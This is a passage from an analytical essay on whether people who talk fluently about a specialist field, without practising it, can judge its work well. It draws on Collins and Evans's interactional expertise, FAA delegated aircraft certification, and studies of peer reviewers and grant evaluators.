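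The logical point is correct, because an observation that people learn faster by watching does not show whether anyone could learn without watching. But Collins and Evans also need a positive case, and their best one is the experiment in which blind people passed as sighted. A sighted judge asked how accurately a person could tell whether a tennis ball had landed on the line or a few millimetres outside it. The blind player answered that tennis players are seldom in line with the line they are judging, and that even a line judge could not see a gap of one millimetre. The player had gone blind in early childhood, too young, Collins and Evans reckon, to have come across tennis or millimetres. The answer is good, but much of it follows from geometry and from knowing how small a millimetre is, which a person can learn by touch. The player may have combined talk with extrapolation, so the answer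 does not show which of them made it possible. Arsal and colleagues later found that sighted judges could tell blind people's descriptions from sighted people's rather better than chance.

Collins and Evans are more persuasive when they ask what being physically near the apparatus contributes. A visitor to a gravitational-wave detector sees long concrete covers, steel tubes in yellow insulation and screens full of displays, many of which Collins himself does not understand. Seeing these things does not teach the visitor how the detector works. Collins benefited from his visits mainly by meeting the people he needed to talk to and gaining some credibility with them. Francis Halzen, a theoretician, directs IceCube, a neutrino detector made from a cubic kilometre of ice at the South Pole, but he had never been to the Pole and had no special skill in building such apparatus. He often visited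 the laboratory near Madison, Wisconsin, where engineers were building the components, but he went to talk to the engineers rather than to be near the apparatus. Collins and Evans admit that the anecdote is not decisive.

Their other example concerns TAMA, a detector in Tokyo that had unexplained noise. Many physicists blamed stray light reflecting off the inside of the beam tube. Collins's host told him this was wrong, because people could knock or shake the tube without affecting the output. Later, at a conference in Kyoto, LIGO's project manager, Gary Sanders, repeated the stray-light explanation to Collins, who changed Sanders's mind by telling him about the shaking. Collins cannot remember whether he shook the tube himself, and he and Evans say that it makes no difference. Sanders certainly had not shaken it, and he gained the same physical understanding from hearing about it.

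This shows that talk can transmit a decisive observation. It is weaker evidence for a third kind of knowledge, because a reader with no interactional expertise can follow the story. Collins's years among the physicists had enabled him to see that a remark made in Tokyo refuted one made in Kyoto. That kind of ability is useful to a judge, and he probably could not have learned it from a textbook.

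When choosing judges, whether practical experience is necessary for understanding matters less than whether it speeds up learning. A university or company can send its judges to the laboratory and let them try some of the work. Ribeiro and Lima's evidence cannot show that each type of immersion sets a ceiling on understanding, partly because people who do the work also tend to hear more talk about it, as Collins and Evans observe. Nobody has separated the two influences. But an organisation would do well to assume that a judge who has watched the work and tried it will understand it sooner than one who has only attended meetings. Collins and Evans agree that this is almost certainly so, and say that a fieldworker would be a fool to refuse the chance to take part.

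### Where talk stops and practice starts

Even if talk gives real understanding, it may be hard to say where that understanding ends and contributory expertise begins. Goddiksen raised this problem in 2014. Suppose a special interactional expert makes suggestions in conversation that help physicists solve a problem. Has that person become a contributory expert? A chemist or a master's student might be useful in a physics laboratory without being a competent researcher there, so being able to do some of the work cannot be enough to make someone a contributory expert.

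Goddiksen proposed two tests. The first is whether a person's contributions help the field progress, and the second is whether they would entitle the person to be an author of scientific papers. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte reject the first because philosophers have never agreed on what scientific progress is, and they prefer the second. Duarte had studied laboratories that reconstruct past climates. Technicians there wash sediment cores and prepare samples for analysis, which they can do without knowing the theory. Other members interpret the data, which requires a command of the field's language. Only interpreting the data led to authorship.

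Reyes-Galindo and Duarte acknowledge that this test could count the managers of large projects as contributory experts, although their expertise is mainly interactional. In these laboratories, fluency separates authors from non-authors more sharply than bench work does. That supports Collins's view of how much of science depends on language, but it makes "contributory" a poor name for the people who do the practical work.

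Goddiksen also thought that students could gain a basic form of interactional expertise from teaching assistants, exercises and published papers. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte answer with a division of tacit knowledge that Collins made in 2010:

- Relational tacit knowledge is what people could put into words but for some reason have not, such as the trick that solves a textbook problem.
- Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the trained body and brain.
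- Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and people acquire it only by living among its members.

They grant that a persistent student could in principle acquire relational and somatic knowledge without help. Collective knowledge includes knowing which problems matter and which papers are out of date, and no student can learn that just by reading the papers.

In 1996 Joseph Weber published a paper linking his old claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Outsiders would have taken it for an ordinary scientific paper, but specialists almost entirely ignored it. Collins and Evans use this example to show part of the minimum for interactional expertise, which is knowing, without being told, which publications the specialists find credible. That is a sensible minimum for fluency, but it is less clearly a virtue in a judge, because the specialists may be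 wrong to ignore a paper, and someone who has fully absorbed their habits will ignore it too.

Plaisance and Kennedy (2014), in *A Pluralistic Approach to Interactional Expertise*, want a broader concept for nearly this reason. They would return to the 2002 definition, under which an interactional expert can interact interestingly with practitioners, and stop treating the imitation game as the mark of the expertise. They argue that interactional experts are valuable because they differ from practitioners. Their main example is the AIDS activists who learned the language of medical research to change how researchers tested drugs. The researchers assumed that nobody should prescribe a drug until trials had shown it was safe. The activists replied that for patients with a fatal disease and no effective treatment, even a drug with serious side effects might do less harm than no drug, and they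 won substantial changes. Plaisance and Kennedy doubt that the activists, who were critical of medicine and in many cases had no training in it, would have passed as researchers.

Collins and Evans agree that passing the game is not a requirement, but they think the broader definition would let in people who only believe they understand a field. Their example is parents who became convinced that the MMR vaccine had caused their child's autism. Many had strong views and an enormous stake in the matter, and journalists found them interesting, but they did not know the research community well enough to tell a sound paper from a cranky one. Collins and colleagues add that when citizens are entitled to intervene in a technical dispute, it is usually because they have contributory expertise of their own, as the Cumbrian sheep farmers did, and seldom because they have interactional expertise.

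Collins and Evans's definition is better for choosing judges, because being interesting to experts is no sign of being right. But Plaisance and Kennedy have found a real weakness in using resemblance to practitioners as a measure, because a judge who always sounds like practitioners is unlikely to tell them anything they have overlooked. Plaisance and Kennedy's example does not quite show that outsiders find technical faults. The activists had to understand the trials in detail, but their objection was largely about how much risk a dying patient may accept.

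Collins concedes that the boundary is unclear in other cases too. Besides the literary critics and peer reviewers mentioned earlier, he lists sports coaches and the managers of large scientific projects. They affect how well the work turns out without doing the physical part of it, and they get better at this with experience. This raises the question of whether managing or reviewing is a practice in its own right. In 2020 he considered coining a term for such cases but decided against it. He suggests that philosophers might separate contributions that depend on bodily skill from those that do not, but he still holds that nothing of practical importance depends on the answer.

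The question matters for judges because, if reviewing and managing are practices, then by Collins's own reasoning nobody learns them by talk alone. A person could be fluent in gravitational-wave physics and still be a beginner at assessing proposals, just as someone fluent in the language of tennis can be a beginner with a racket. Judges would need practice at judging, and presumably some way of finding out when they had judged badly.

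### The version that judging needs

An organisation that relies on non-practising judges needs people to be able to gain enough understanding to tell good work from bad through some kind of contact short of doing the work competently. That requirement is weaker than the strong interactional hypothesis, which holds that talk alone is enough, so the organisation does not have to settle how much of a body Madeleine had.

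Part of this claim survives the criticism. People do acquire an understanding of other people's work that goes beyond what they could learn from reading but falls short of being able to do that work. Collins's argument with Barish and his exchange with Sanders are examples, and none of the critics discussed here gives a good reason to deny that such understanding exists. Whether it counts as a third kind of knowledge depends on how finely one divides the other two.

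Collins's further claim, that fluent speakers judge as well as practitioners, depends on what he means by "the same" judgements. He explains in an appendix to *Interactional Imogen* that, in an imitation game, the judge would fail to tell the fluent speaker from the practitioner, however hard the questions. This definition covers only what people say in conversation, so anyone who passes a hard enough game counts as judging as well as a practitioner, whether or not they can find the mistake in a new design.

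Collins has been more cautious about his own case. Reyes-Galindo and Duarte cite his suggestion that an interactional expert like him would be more likely than a half-trained graduate student to recognise a relevant problem in gravitational-wave physics, "though perhaps not a relevant solution". Reflecting on his argument with Barish, he wrote that interactional expertise is hardly ever a sufficient basis for judgements about noise in the detector. His reason was social. Barish had to act on his judgement and take responsibility for it, whereas Collins's opinion had no practical consequences. That explains why the decision belonged to Barish, but it leaves open which of them was more likely to be right about the noise.

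## Does talking like an expert make someone a good judge?

Collins nevertheless gives interactional expertise a large part in judging. Collins describes it as enabling people to make "sound technical judgments" in a field, and Collins and Evans hold that, for this purpose, understanding gained from talk can be as good as a practitioner's. His reasons come from watching how science runs, since managers, reviewers and funding committees all pass judgement on work they do not do. The inference needs three premises, which Collins does not list separately:

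- People make technical decisions by talking.
- A fluent person understands the talk.
- Anyone who understands the talk well enough can judge the work.

### Committees decide by talking

The committees that Collins watched fit the claim that people make technical decisions by talking. But he adds that the talk, at best, reported the overall outcome of calculations and experiments done elsewhere. A committee that hears only the outcome of a calculation can decide no better than the calculation allows, and somebody with contributory expertise had to do that calculation. Two listeners may also learn different things from the same report. If a speaker mentions the sensitivity of a new detector, a member who has built one may realise that the figure is too good to be true, while a fluent member who has never built one may know only that people quote figures like it.

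Talk matters even where there is a physical test. Before the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves a new jet engine, testers run it at high speed and fire birds into it from a cannon. *Watching the Watchmaker* (Downer, 2009) describes the arguments about this test. The birds hit the engine at 200 knots, but critics wanted a higher speed because aircraft may fly at up to 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that a faster bird would strain the engine less, because at 200 knots each fan blade takes the heaviest slice of bird at the worst angle. The Airline Pilots Association doubted that anyone had proved this.

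What a pass means therefore depends on judgements that people reached by arguing, which supports Collins. But someone fluent in this dispute could state both positions accurately without knowing who was right about the slices.

There is better evidence that people who can talk like experts understand what experts say. Collins kept up with Barish, and in the 2015 game his marks separated the specialists from the astronomers. But his understanding had gone out of date on one point without his noticing, and the first game excluded mathematics. People are also bad at telling whether they understand something. Collins and Evans remark that a clear explanation of science makes readers feel they understand it when they do not. A clear proposal could mislead a judge in the same way.

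### Is understanding the talk enough?

The inference from talking like an expert to being a good judge is weakest at the step from understanding to judging. Collins says managers of large projects have to make decisions "worthy of the respect" of the scientists they manage. In open-ended work there may be no better standard at the time, but it depends on the specialists' agreement, so a manager who shares their mistake will keep their respect, at least until the mistake is discovered.

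Collins did well in his argument with Barish, but he was building on doubts that Spero, an insider, already had. When he later tried to work out some principles of data analysis for himself, he ended up in the dispute with physicists that he and Evans call futile. Two episodes are weak evidence, but they suggest that years of conversation had taught Collins what physicists doubted and why, but not how to derive a result they had not already discussed. A judge of open-ended work sometimes needs to do that, because a new proposal may have a flaw that nobody has discussed yet.

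Practitioners know most of one another's work only through talk, so Collins thinks an outsider who learns only the language is "not much worse off than the novice". But a new member of a gravitational-wave group has normally spent years studying physics, solving problems and doing experiments, and Collins had not.

### Judging the person instead of the work

Someone who cannot assess a piece of work may still be able to assess whoever did it. This is the usual purpose of meta-expertise, and Collins and colleagues divide it according to what the judge relies on:

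- Domain-specific discrimination is the ability of people inside a field to judge one another by non-technical signs. Gravitational-wave physicists, for instance, weighed a colleague's results by his honesty in an earlier collaboration, his past failures, inside information, the prestige of his university and even his nationality.
- Local discrimination depends on knowing a particular place or organisation. People living near the Sellafield nuclear plant in Cumbria doubted its reassurances because it had been less than open with them before.
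- Downward discrimination is recognising that somebody knows less than oneself. One protester argued that genetically modified crops would be radioactive because scientists had used radioactive markers to develop them, and it takes very little science to see the mistake.
- Technical connoisseurship is familiarity with a finished product, such as a householder's ability to see whether someone has laid the bathroom tiles properly.

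They also describe how managers can use a skill learned in another field to discount experts who oversell their own approach. Finally, anyone can look up a person's credentials, experience and track record, although Collins thinks these matter less than the other forms.

All of these ways of judging have gaps. Downward discrimination is useless to a judge who knows less than the author, as a non-practising judge usually does. The householder can see that a tile is crooked but can't tell whether the adhesive will hold. Among the physicists' signs, a history of failures is some evidence about the next result, but nationality is almost none.

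A good track record can also mislead. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki, the president of South Africa, was resisting demands to give pregnant women anti-retroviral drugs, which reduce the risk of passing HIV to the child. Among the scientists who influenced him were Kary Mullis, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, and the virologist Peter Duesberg. Collins and Evans describe both men's expertise as outdated.

The same case shows what a special interactional expert can do well. Mbeki told parliament that a large scientific literature alleged that the drug AZT was dangerous, and he urged members to read it on the internet. By then mainstream researchers hardly disagreed about giving pregnant women short courses of the drug. Collins and colleagues argue that a social scientist who knew the HIV research community could have told Mbeki that he was misrepresenting its views. That seems right, because people learn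 what specialists think by spending time with them. Finding out whether the specialists are correct is a different task.

### A paper that ten physicists ignored

The survey mentioned earlier, in which gravitational-wave physicists declined to study a paper attacking their detectors, shows domain-specific discrimination in use. In *Rejecting Knowledge Claims*, Collins calls the paper's author John Clapham, a pseudonym. Clapham argued that detectors like LIGO's could never register a gravitational wave because their light travels through a vacuum, and the effect would appear only if the light passed through some material. As far as Collins could judge, the paper had all the marks of serious physics, but he guessed that the specialists would ignore it.

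He emailed the paper to a dozen of them and ten replied, five of whom were very senior. Two had heard of the journal, one had heard of Clapham and none had heard of the paper. None intended to study it further, and only two would ask for anyone else's opinion. They had little time to read work by strangers. One kept a folder of about 800 papers that he wanted to read but had not got round to.

Collins listed eight factors in the rejection. They include the unknown journal and author, the odd style (one physicist said the abstract was "protesting too much") and the attack on relativity, a kind of argument Collins called past its "sell-by date". The physicists' training had also steered them towards some journals and away from others. Clapham had little record of achievement that they recognised, and his paper relied on his own work and a small group of other papers, many from the same journal.

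Collins then asked how many of these signs he could have used himself, after nearly forty years of contact with the field. He had never heard of the journal or the author either, but he could not infer anything from this because he did not know which ones a physicist should have heard of. The citations looked more promising until one respondent pointed out that Collins cited himself about as often as Clapham did. Only the sell-by date helped, and from that one clue he correctly predicted the verdict, though he had found nothing wrong with the paper when he read it. He knew the physicists well enough to say what they would think, which is useful, but he could not have reached their conclusion by examining the physics.

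Collins stresses that the grounds for rejection were mostly tacit, which is true of style and of knowing what one ought to have heard of. But several respondents also gave reasons any physicist could write down. One said that Clapham ignored experiments showing that light travels at the same speed in every direction. A couple said that the effects, if real, would have turned up in other kinds of experiment. One senior theorist rejected the paper on purely technical grounds, because it contradicted calculations he had done years before. Collins replies that those calculations rested on premises Clapham was disputing. Even so, a judge with broad training in physics could have raised the point about the speed of light without knowing the specialists' reading habits.

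Collins and Thorne come close to conceding in 2026 that talking like an expert is not enough to make someone a good judge. They write that Collins, despite his demonstrated understanding of gravitational-wave physics, had not served an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before he entered the specialism. But general training may not be enough either. A very experienced physicist from another field read a draft of the study, searched for Clapham online and saw "no obvious red flags". The ten respondents had both general training and contact with specialists in the field.

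Their signs were good for identifying an outsider. A sound paper by somebody equally obscure, or a flawed one by a respected colleague in a leading journal, would have been a harder test, but Collins sent them neither. An unfamiliar name would have counted against the sound paper, and nothing on the list except perhaps style would have counted against the flawed one. The respondents knew they might reject a sound paper by an unknown author, and one mentioned the risk of missing an unknown Einstein.

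### Approving the engineers because nobody can fully check the aircraft

Aviation regulators have a formal system that relies on judging people. Downer argues that the FAA assesses the people who build aeroplanes because it cannot fully assess the aeroplanes. Money is only part of the reason. Engineers have to interpret the safety rules, and doing this well takes years of close work with the system in question. Insiders generally agree that meeting the standards and passing the tests does not guarantee a safe aircraft. In 1989 an internal FAA review examined the flight management system of the Boeing 747-400, which was very advanced for its time. FAA staff had delegated practically all the work of certifying it because they did not know the system well enough to contribute to the tests or verify the results.

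The FAA therefore deputises engineers who work for the manufacturers, usually with 15 to 20 years' experience, to check calculations and oversee tests on aircraft that their own employer is building. It had about three of these deputies for every member of its certification staff in 1980, and eleven by 1992. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, estimated in 1993 that the deputies were doing 90 to 95 per cent of the regulatory work.

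FAA staff choose, train and supervise the deputies. They also pick up gossip in their constant dealings with manufacturers about who is careful, who is honest and which designs worry people. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation and says the FAA has interactional expertise in Collins and Evans's sense. Its staff cannot design an airliner, but they know the designers well enough to tell whose word to trust.

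If Downer is right about that, his case supports meta-expertise and counts against the idea that understanding the talk is enough for judging the work. The staff knew whom to trust but still could not check the flight management system. Downer did not test their fluency, so perhaps they had too little of it. But an engineer told him that the best way to separate people who understand such systems from people who "talk a good game" is to rely on their peers. On this account, a regulator's fluency is valuable mainly because it gives access to practitioners, who are still needed to judge the work directly.

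It is difficult to say how well regulators' judgement of people works. Investigators identified the cause of 120 major accidents between 1982 and 1991, and attributed only 12.5 per cent of them to the aircraft's design or systems. That is reassuring, but the regulators' judgement is not the only reason for it, because manufacturers also have strong reasons to build safe aircraft. Airlines cancelled options to buy the DC-10 after a series of crashes, and its maker, McDonnell Douglas, never recovered. Crashes also serve as an outcome check, though a terrible one, because they expose faults that every judge missed.

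Regulators who depend on a community's opinion tend to take on its assumptions. Safety campaigners have long argued for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats, since people could survive about 80 per cent of US airline accidents. According to Downer, the FAA has struggled to make the case for these measures because it thinks of a safe aeroplane as one that does not crash.

The Boeing 737 Max is the hardest case for second-order regulation. Two of these aircraft crashed after the FAA had certified the design as safe. *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority*, from Brookings, reports that a badly designed Boeing safety system contributed greatly to both accidents, and that the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing. A regulator who relies on trusted insiders gets no warning when the insiders miss a fault or keep quiet about it. But the crashes don't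 show that FAA staff would have done better by inspecting the aircraft themselves, given how little they could check on the 747-400.

### What a weaker judge lets through

An invented example shows how much a judge's ability to find fault can matter. Suppose that 20 of 100 pieces of work are flawed, and that no outcome check can identify them in time. Two judges each review all 100, and each accepts 72 of the 80 sound pieces. The stronger judge catches 14 of the flawed pieces and accepts 6, so 6 of the 78 pieces accepted (7.7 per cent) are flawed. The weaker judge, who is fluent in the field but worse at finding fault, catches 7 and accepts 13, so 13 of the 85 pieces accepted (15.3 per cent) are flawed.

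The weaker judge lets through flawed work at twice the rate of the stronger one. This difference would be easy to overlook, because the stronger judge decides correctly 86 times in 100 and the weaker one 79 times. They also reject equal amounts of sound work, so good authors have no more reason to complain about one than the other.

Now suppose that the authors polish everything until it looks right, with a confident style, sensible citations and no odd formatting. Each judge will now miss the flaws they had caught only because the work looked wrong. Say the stronger judge had caught 2 of the 14 that way and the other 12 by examining the substance, while the weaker judge had caught 5 of the 7 by looks. If both still wrongly reject 8 sound pieces, the results are as follows.

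| Judge | Work | Flawed pieces caught, of 20 | Pieces accepted | Share of accepted work that is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger | Unpolished | 14 | 78 | 7.7% |
| Weaker | Unpolished | 7 | 85 | 15.3% |
| Stronger | Polished | 12 | 80 | 10.0% |
| Weaker | Polished | 2 | 90 | 20.0% |

The gap between the judges grows from 7.6 to 10 percentage points. The weaker judge now rejects a tenth of the flawed work and a tenth of the sound work, so the accepted pool contains the same proportion of flawed work as it would with no review. The judge would probably not notice this, since reading polished work feels like understanding it.

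The gap grows because the example assumes that the weaker judge depends more on appearances. If polishing made each judge miss five more flawed pieces of work, the gap would shrink slightly, to 6.7 points. Collins's reading of Clapham's paper fits the assumption, but it is one reading of one paper. An organisation could test its judges by planting the same flaws in a rough and a polished version of some work, giving each version to different judges and counting the flaws they find. Researchers have tested peer reviewers in a similar way, by planting errors in manuscripts.

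## Peer reviewers: what they catch and how closeness to the work matters

Peer review is a good way to test what Collins says about judging, since a journal or a funder can give the same work to hundreds of reviewers and compare the results. But most evidence about reviewers concerns people who practise something close to the work they judge, even if they have never done that particular work. A cardiologist who referees a trial of two ways of keeping medical records may never have run such a trial, but has probably done some medical research and still treats patients. Someone who practises nothing in the field would presumably do no better.

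### What reviewers catch

*Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) describes an experiment at the medical journal BMJ. Godlee and two colleagues took a paper the journal was about to publish, put eight errors into it and sent it to 420 potential reviewers, of whom 221 responded. The reviewers found two errors on average. Nobody found more than five, and 16 per cent found none. The experiment tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper or when they have to sign their reports, and neither made a difference. If every reviewer had had the same one-in-four chance of finding each error, about 10 per cent would have found none, so some reviewers were probably a good deal worse than others.

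The BMJ later ran a larger trial to test whether training would help. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, took three published papers, each reporting a randomised trial of a way of organising clinical work. They removed the authors' names, changed the titles and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, report that the reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30 per cent. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a fault in how the researchers had allocated participants to groups.

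Some reviewers may have stopped looking once they had found enough errors to reject a paper, so the averages may understate what they could have found. But this cannot explain why reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than the others. Fewer than 40 per cent of them noticed the biased randomisation, although Schroter and colleagues thought all three papers should be rejected. The artificial setting does not fully explain the missed errors either. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* reports that reviewers of real manuscripts identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials.

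A paper with nine major errors gives a reviewer nine chances to notice that something is wrong, but a real paper may have only one serious flaw. If each of three independent reviewers has a 30 per cent chance of noticing it, all three will miss it about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). The true figure will vary a lot because some flaws are easier to see than others.

Training helped a little. One group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop on how to check a trial's methods, and another studied a package based on the same materials at home. On the second paper, two to three months later, the home-study group found 3.14 major errors, the workshop group 2.96, and reviewers with no training 2.13. On the third paper, about six months after that, the figures were 3.37, 3.18 and 2.71, in the same order. Schroter and colleagues found that these differences were no longer statistically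 significant after adjusting for the reviewers' first scores and the number of comparisons. They conclude that there was no longer evidence of benefit, but the home-study group still found two-thirds of an error more than the untrained group, so the benefit may have shrunk without disappearing. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of training for reviewers and also concluded that it may slightly improve how well they detect errors.

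Trained reviewers also became more likely to recommend rejection. On the second paper, 92 per cent of the home-study group and 84 per cent of the workshop group did so, against 76 per cent of the untrained group. The trained reviewers did find more errors, so they were probably not just being harsher. But every paper in the trial deserved rejection, so a reviewer who had learned to reject everything would have done very well on this measure.

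On these results, a special interactional expert who judged as well as the BMJ's practising reviewers would still miss about 70 per cent of the major errors in a paper like these. The low scores also make it hard to show that one kind of judge is worse than another. *Keep calm and carry on* reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58 errors, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With that much variation, an experiment would need about 115 judges in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from 2.6 errors to 1.9, far more than Collins and Evans had in their early imitation games.

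Finding most of the errors in the BMJ study also didn't require the tacit knowledge Collins describes. Schroter and colleagues chose trials of medical records and communication because these apply to every area of health care, and a reviewer could find a fault in the randomisation by knowing how trials work in general. The equivalent of the TEA laser's long lead would be an error that only somebody who had run that kind of trial would spot. Schroter and colleagues warn editors that reviewers are especially likely to miss errors in a study's context, and familiarity with the subject may matter more for those errors. *The role of large language models in the peer-review process* cites a similar test in which GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, found 7 of 13 inserted errors, about as many as human reviewers.

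### Closer reviewers give lower scores

A funder that wants to know whether close specialists judge better also has to separate strictness from accuracy. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) did part of this with a real grant competition at an American medical school, which attracted 150 short proposals on endocrine disease (disorders of the hormone system). The 142 evaluators all came from the school and had published an average of 101 papers each. Some had published on endocrine disease, some had only written papers with people who had, and some had no link to the subject.

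Each evaluator scored a randomly assigned set of 15 proposals from 1 to 10 for their likely impact. The evaluators worked alone and did not know who had written the proposals. To measure distance, a professional librarian indexed each proposal with the subject terms that the US National Library of Medicine uses for medical papers. Boudreau and colleagues then compared these terms with the ones on the evaluator's own publications:

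similarity = (p · e) / (|p| |e|)

Here p is a list of ones and zeros showing which terms apply to the proposal, and e lists how many of the evaluator's papers carry each term. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which is largest when the evaluator's papers concentrate on the proposal's topics. Boudreau and colleagues turned this into a percentile, with the closest pairs at 1 and the most distant at 100, and estimated its effect on scores:

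score = β × distance + evaluator effect + proposal effect + error

The evaluator effect allows for some people scoring every proposal generously, and the proposal effect for some proposals being better than others. The estimate of β was 0.86 (standard error 0.33), so the most distant evaluators scored a proposal almost a point higher than the closest ones did. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 0.2 to 1.5 points. The estimated effect is still large, because the standard deviation of the scores was only 1.7 points after Boudreau and colleagues removed the evaluator and proposal effects.

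Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists see more in a proposal, and that the extra things they see are mostly problems. A distant reader can grasp what a project promises but may not know that its method has failed before. This explanation is plausible, and someone who doubts that fluency is enough for judging would expect it. But Boudreau and colleagues could not observe how good the proposals were. β would be the same if specialists took a point off every proposal in their own area, sound or unsound.

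Boudreau and colleagues argue indirectly against another possible explanation, that the specialists were marking down competitors. Scores rose steadily with distance, without a sudden drop among the closest pairs, and the effect was much the same for senior and junior evaluators. The study also found no sign of favouritism towards close work. Self-interest could in principle have a gradual effect, but authors were anonymous and evaluators worked alone, so there was little opportunity for it.

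Boudreau and colleagues looked for signs of accuracy by ranking the proposals on their closest evaluators' scores and comparing this with the ranking on everybody's scores. Proposals moved by 31.8 places on average. Two unrelated rankings of 150 proposals would differ by about 50 places, and a ranking that uses fewer scores would move a good deal by chance, because differences between proposals explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores and differences between evaluators explained 19 per cent. The shift is therefore less remarkable than their description of it as "staggering" implies. There is better evidence in what happened when they removed some of the noise from the closest evaluators' scores, which moved the two rankings further apart among the best proposals. This suggests that the closest evaluators were picking up real differences that the larger group missed, though it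 does not prove that they were right about them.

If distant judges shared the same errors, a funder could not make up for their distance by recruiting more of them. Averaging cancels the errors that judges make independently, but if none of the distant judges knows that a method has failed before, the average will not reflect that failure.

Boudreau and colleagues found that close evaluators were no more lenient toward novel proposals than distant evaluators were. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many pairs of its subject terms had never appeared together in the medical literature. Moving from the least to the most novel proposals lowered the score by 2.67 points, mostly because of the most novel fifth. They could not rule out that novel proposals really were worse on average.

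### Better informed and more biased

Unlike Boudreau and colleagues, the economist Danielle Li had a measure of quality that did not depend on the reviewers. Her working paper *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (2013) covers almost 100,000 applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), whose committees consist of active scientists. She matched the titles of applications with papers that the same applicants published soon afterwards, and counted the citations to those papers. This worked even for rejected applications, because applicants for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research by the time they apply.

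Li called a reviewer "related" to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Her method distinguishes knowledge from favouritism by their effects on strong and weak applications. If related reviewers only know more, strong applications should do better with them and weak ones should do worse. If they are only partial to their own area, both should do better. In her model, a reviewer recommends an unrelated application when its expected quality exceeds U, the value of spending the money elsewhere, and a related one when it exceeds U − B, where B is the reviewer's bias.

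She compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of committee members but by different numbers of "permanent" members. She held the total constant because applicants cited by many reviewers are probably better scientists than those cited by few. Permanent members serve four-year terms and have more influence than temporary members, who have similar scientific qualifications.

Li found that each additional related permanent member raised an applicant's chance of funding by 3.1 per cent, the same increase that a quarter of a standard deviation of extra quality would have brought. Committees were also better at telling good applications from bad ones when they included related members. The correlation Li uses to show this was over 50 per cent higher for applicants who worked in the same area as at least one permanent member.

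On balance, closeness helped slightly. Li estimated that treating related applicants as if they were unrelated would lower the quality of NIH-funded research, measured by later citations and publications, by two to three per cent. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the figure from the published version at around 3 per cent. Li (2017) writes in that version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias. Citations come largely from the applicant's fellow specialists, so a reviewer who predicts them well may partly be predicting what the field will find interesting.

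Boudreau and colleagues found that close reviewers give lower scores, while Li found that related reviewers help applicants. Boudreau and colleagues point out that NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in committee, whereas their own evaluators did neither. The studies also measure closeness differently. Someone can work on the same topic as an applicant without thinking much of the applicant's papers, but a reviewer who has cited those papers has usually found some use for them. Together, the results suggest that reviewers are more critical when they know the subject well and more generous when they know and value the author, though neither study tested this directly.

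Closeness improves a system that already works to some extent. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, studied more than 130,000 grants funded by the NIH and found that those with better review scores had better research outcomes, even after allowing for the investigator's background. So reviewers who would miss most of the errors in a manuscript can still rank proposals usefully. But everyone in these comparisons was an accomplished researcher. Even the most distant of Boudreau and colleagues' evaluators were leading medical scientists from another specialty, so we can learn little from the comparison about a judge who has never done research, or who gave it up long ago.

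### Age, service and current research

Studies of reviewers' careers are a little more relevant to the lapsed practitioner. Callaham and Tercier (2007), in *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, surveyed 306 reviewers for the journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine* and compared their backgrounds with editors' ratings of 2,856 of their reviews. Academic rank, training in critical appraisal and having led a grant-funded project made no difference. Reviewers who worked in university hospitals did somewhat better.

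In a simple comparison, reviewers within ten years of finishing their training had 1.66 times the odds of producing an acceptable review. Callaham and Tercier's abstract lists relative youth among the significant predictors, but the results do not list it for the analysis that controls for other characteristics. Relative youth would not have helped an editor much, since even the full models scored 0.52 and 0.53 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. One reason may be that the journal drops reviewers who regularly do badly, which leaves fewer differences to predict.

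Earlier studies, which Callaham and Tercier summarise, mostly favour younger reviewers:

- Evans, McNutt and Fletcher (1993), in *The characteristics of peer reviewers who produce good-quality reviews*, studied 201 reviewers and found that those under 40 and those from top American institutions did better. (This is a different Evans from Collins's co-author.) A reviewer with both advantages, whom the editor knew personally and who did not know the authors' identity, had an 87 per cent chance of writing a good review, against 7 per cent for a reviewer with none of these. Only 4 per cent of reviewers had all four.
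- Kliewer found that the scores of a radiology journal's reviewers fell with age, with the largest drop at 60.
- Black found that reviewers for the BMJ did better if they were under 40 or had training in epidemiology or statistics, but this explained only 2 per cent of the variation in quality.

None of this shows that people judge worse because they have stopped doing the work. Older reviewers may have less time, or may have trained before their field took statistics seriously. A study of age also doesn't separate a 60-year-old researcher who still runs experiments from one who stopped at 45. All these studies measure the quality of a review by an editor's opinion, and editors may give high marks to a thorough, well-written report that misses the fatal flaw. *Why training and specialization is needed for peer review* cites evidence that reviewers' performance declines with time, but boredom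 could explain a decline just as well as having stopped doing the work.

Black's study recorded whether reviewers were currently doing research, and according to Callaham and Tercier this had no association with the quality of their reviews. But Schroter and colleagues, who include Black, list being a current investigator among the factors "known to influence the quality of reviews", and they balanced their groups for it when they randomised reviewers. The two statements may reflect different analyses, only one of which controls for age and training. The BMJ reviewers who were no longer doing research were presumably still working in medicine and reading the journals. These activities helped them judge research, and a manager who has been away from the bench for fifteen years has much less of this continuing contact.

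## Managers who judge specialist work they cannot do

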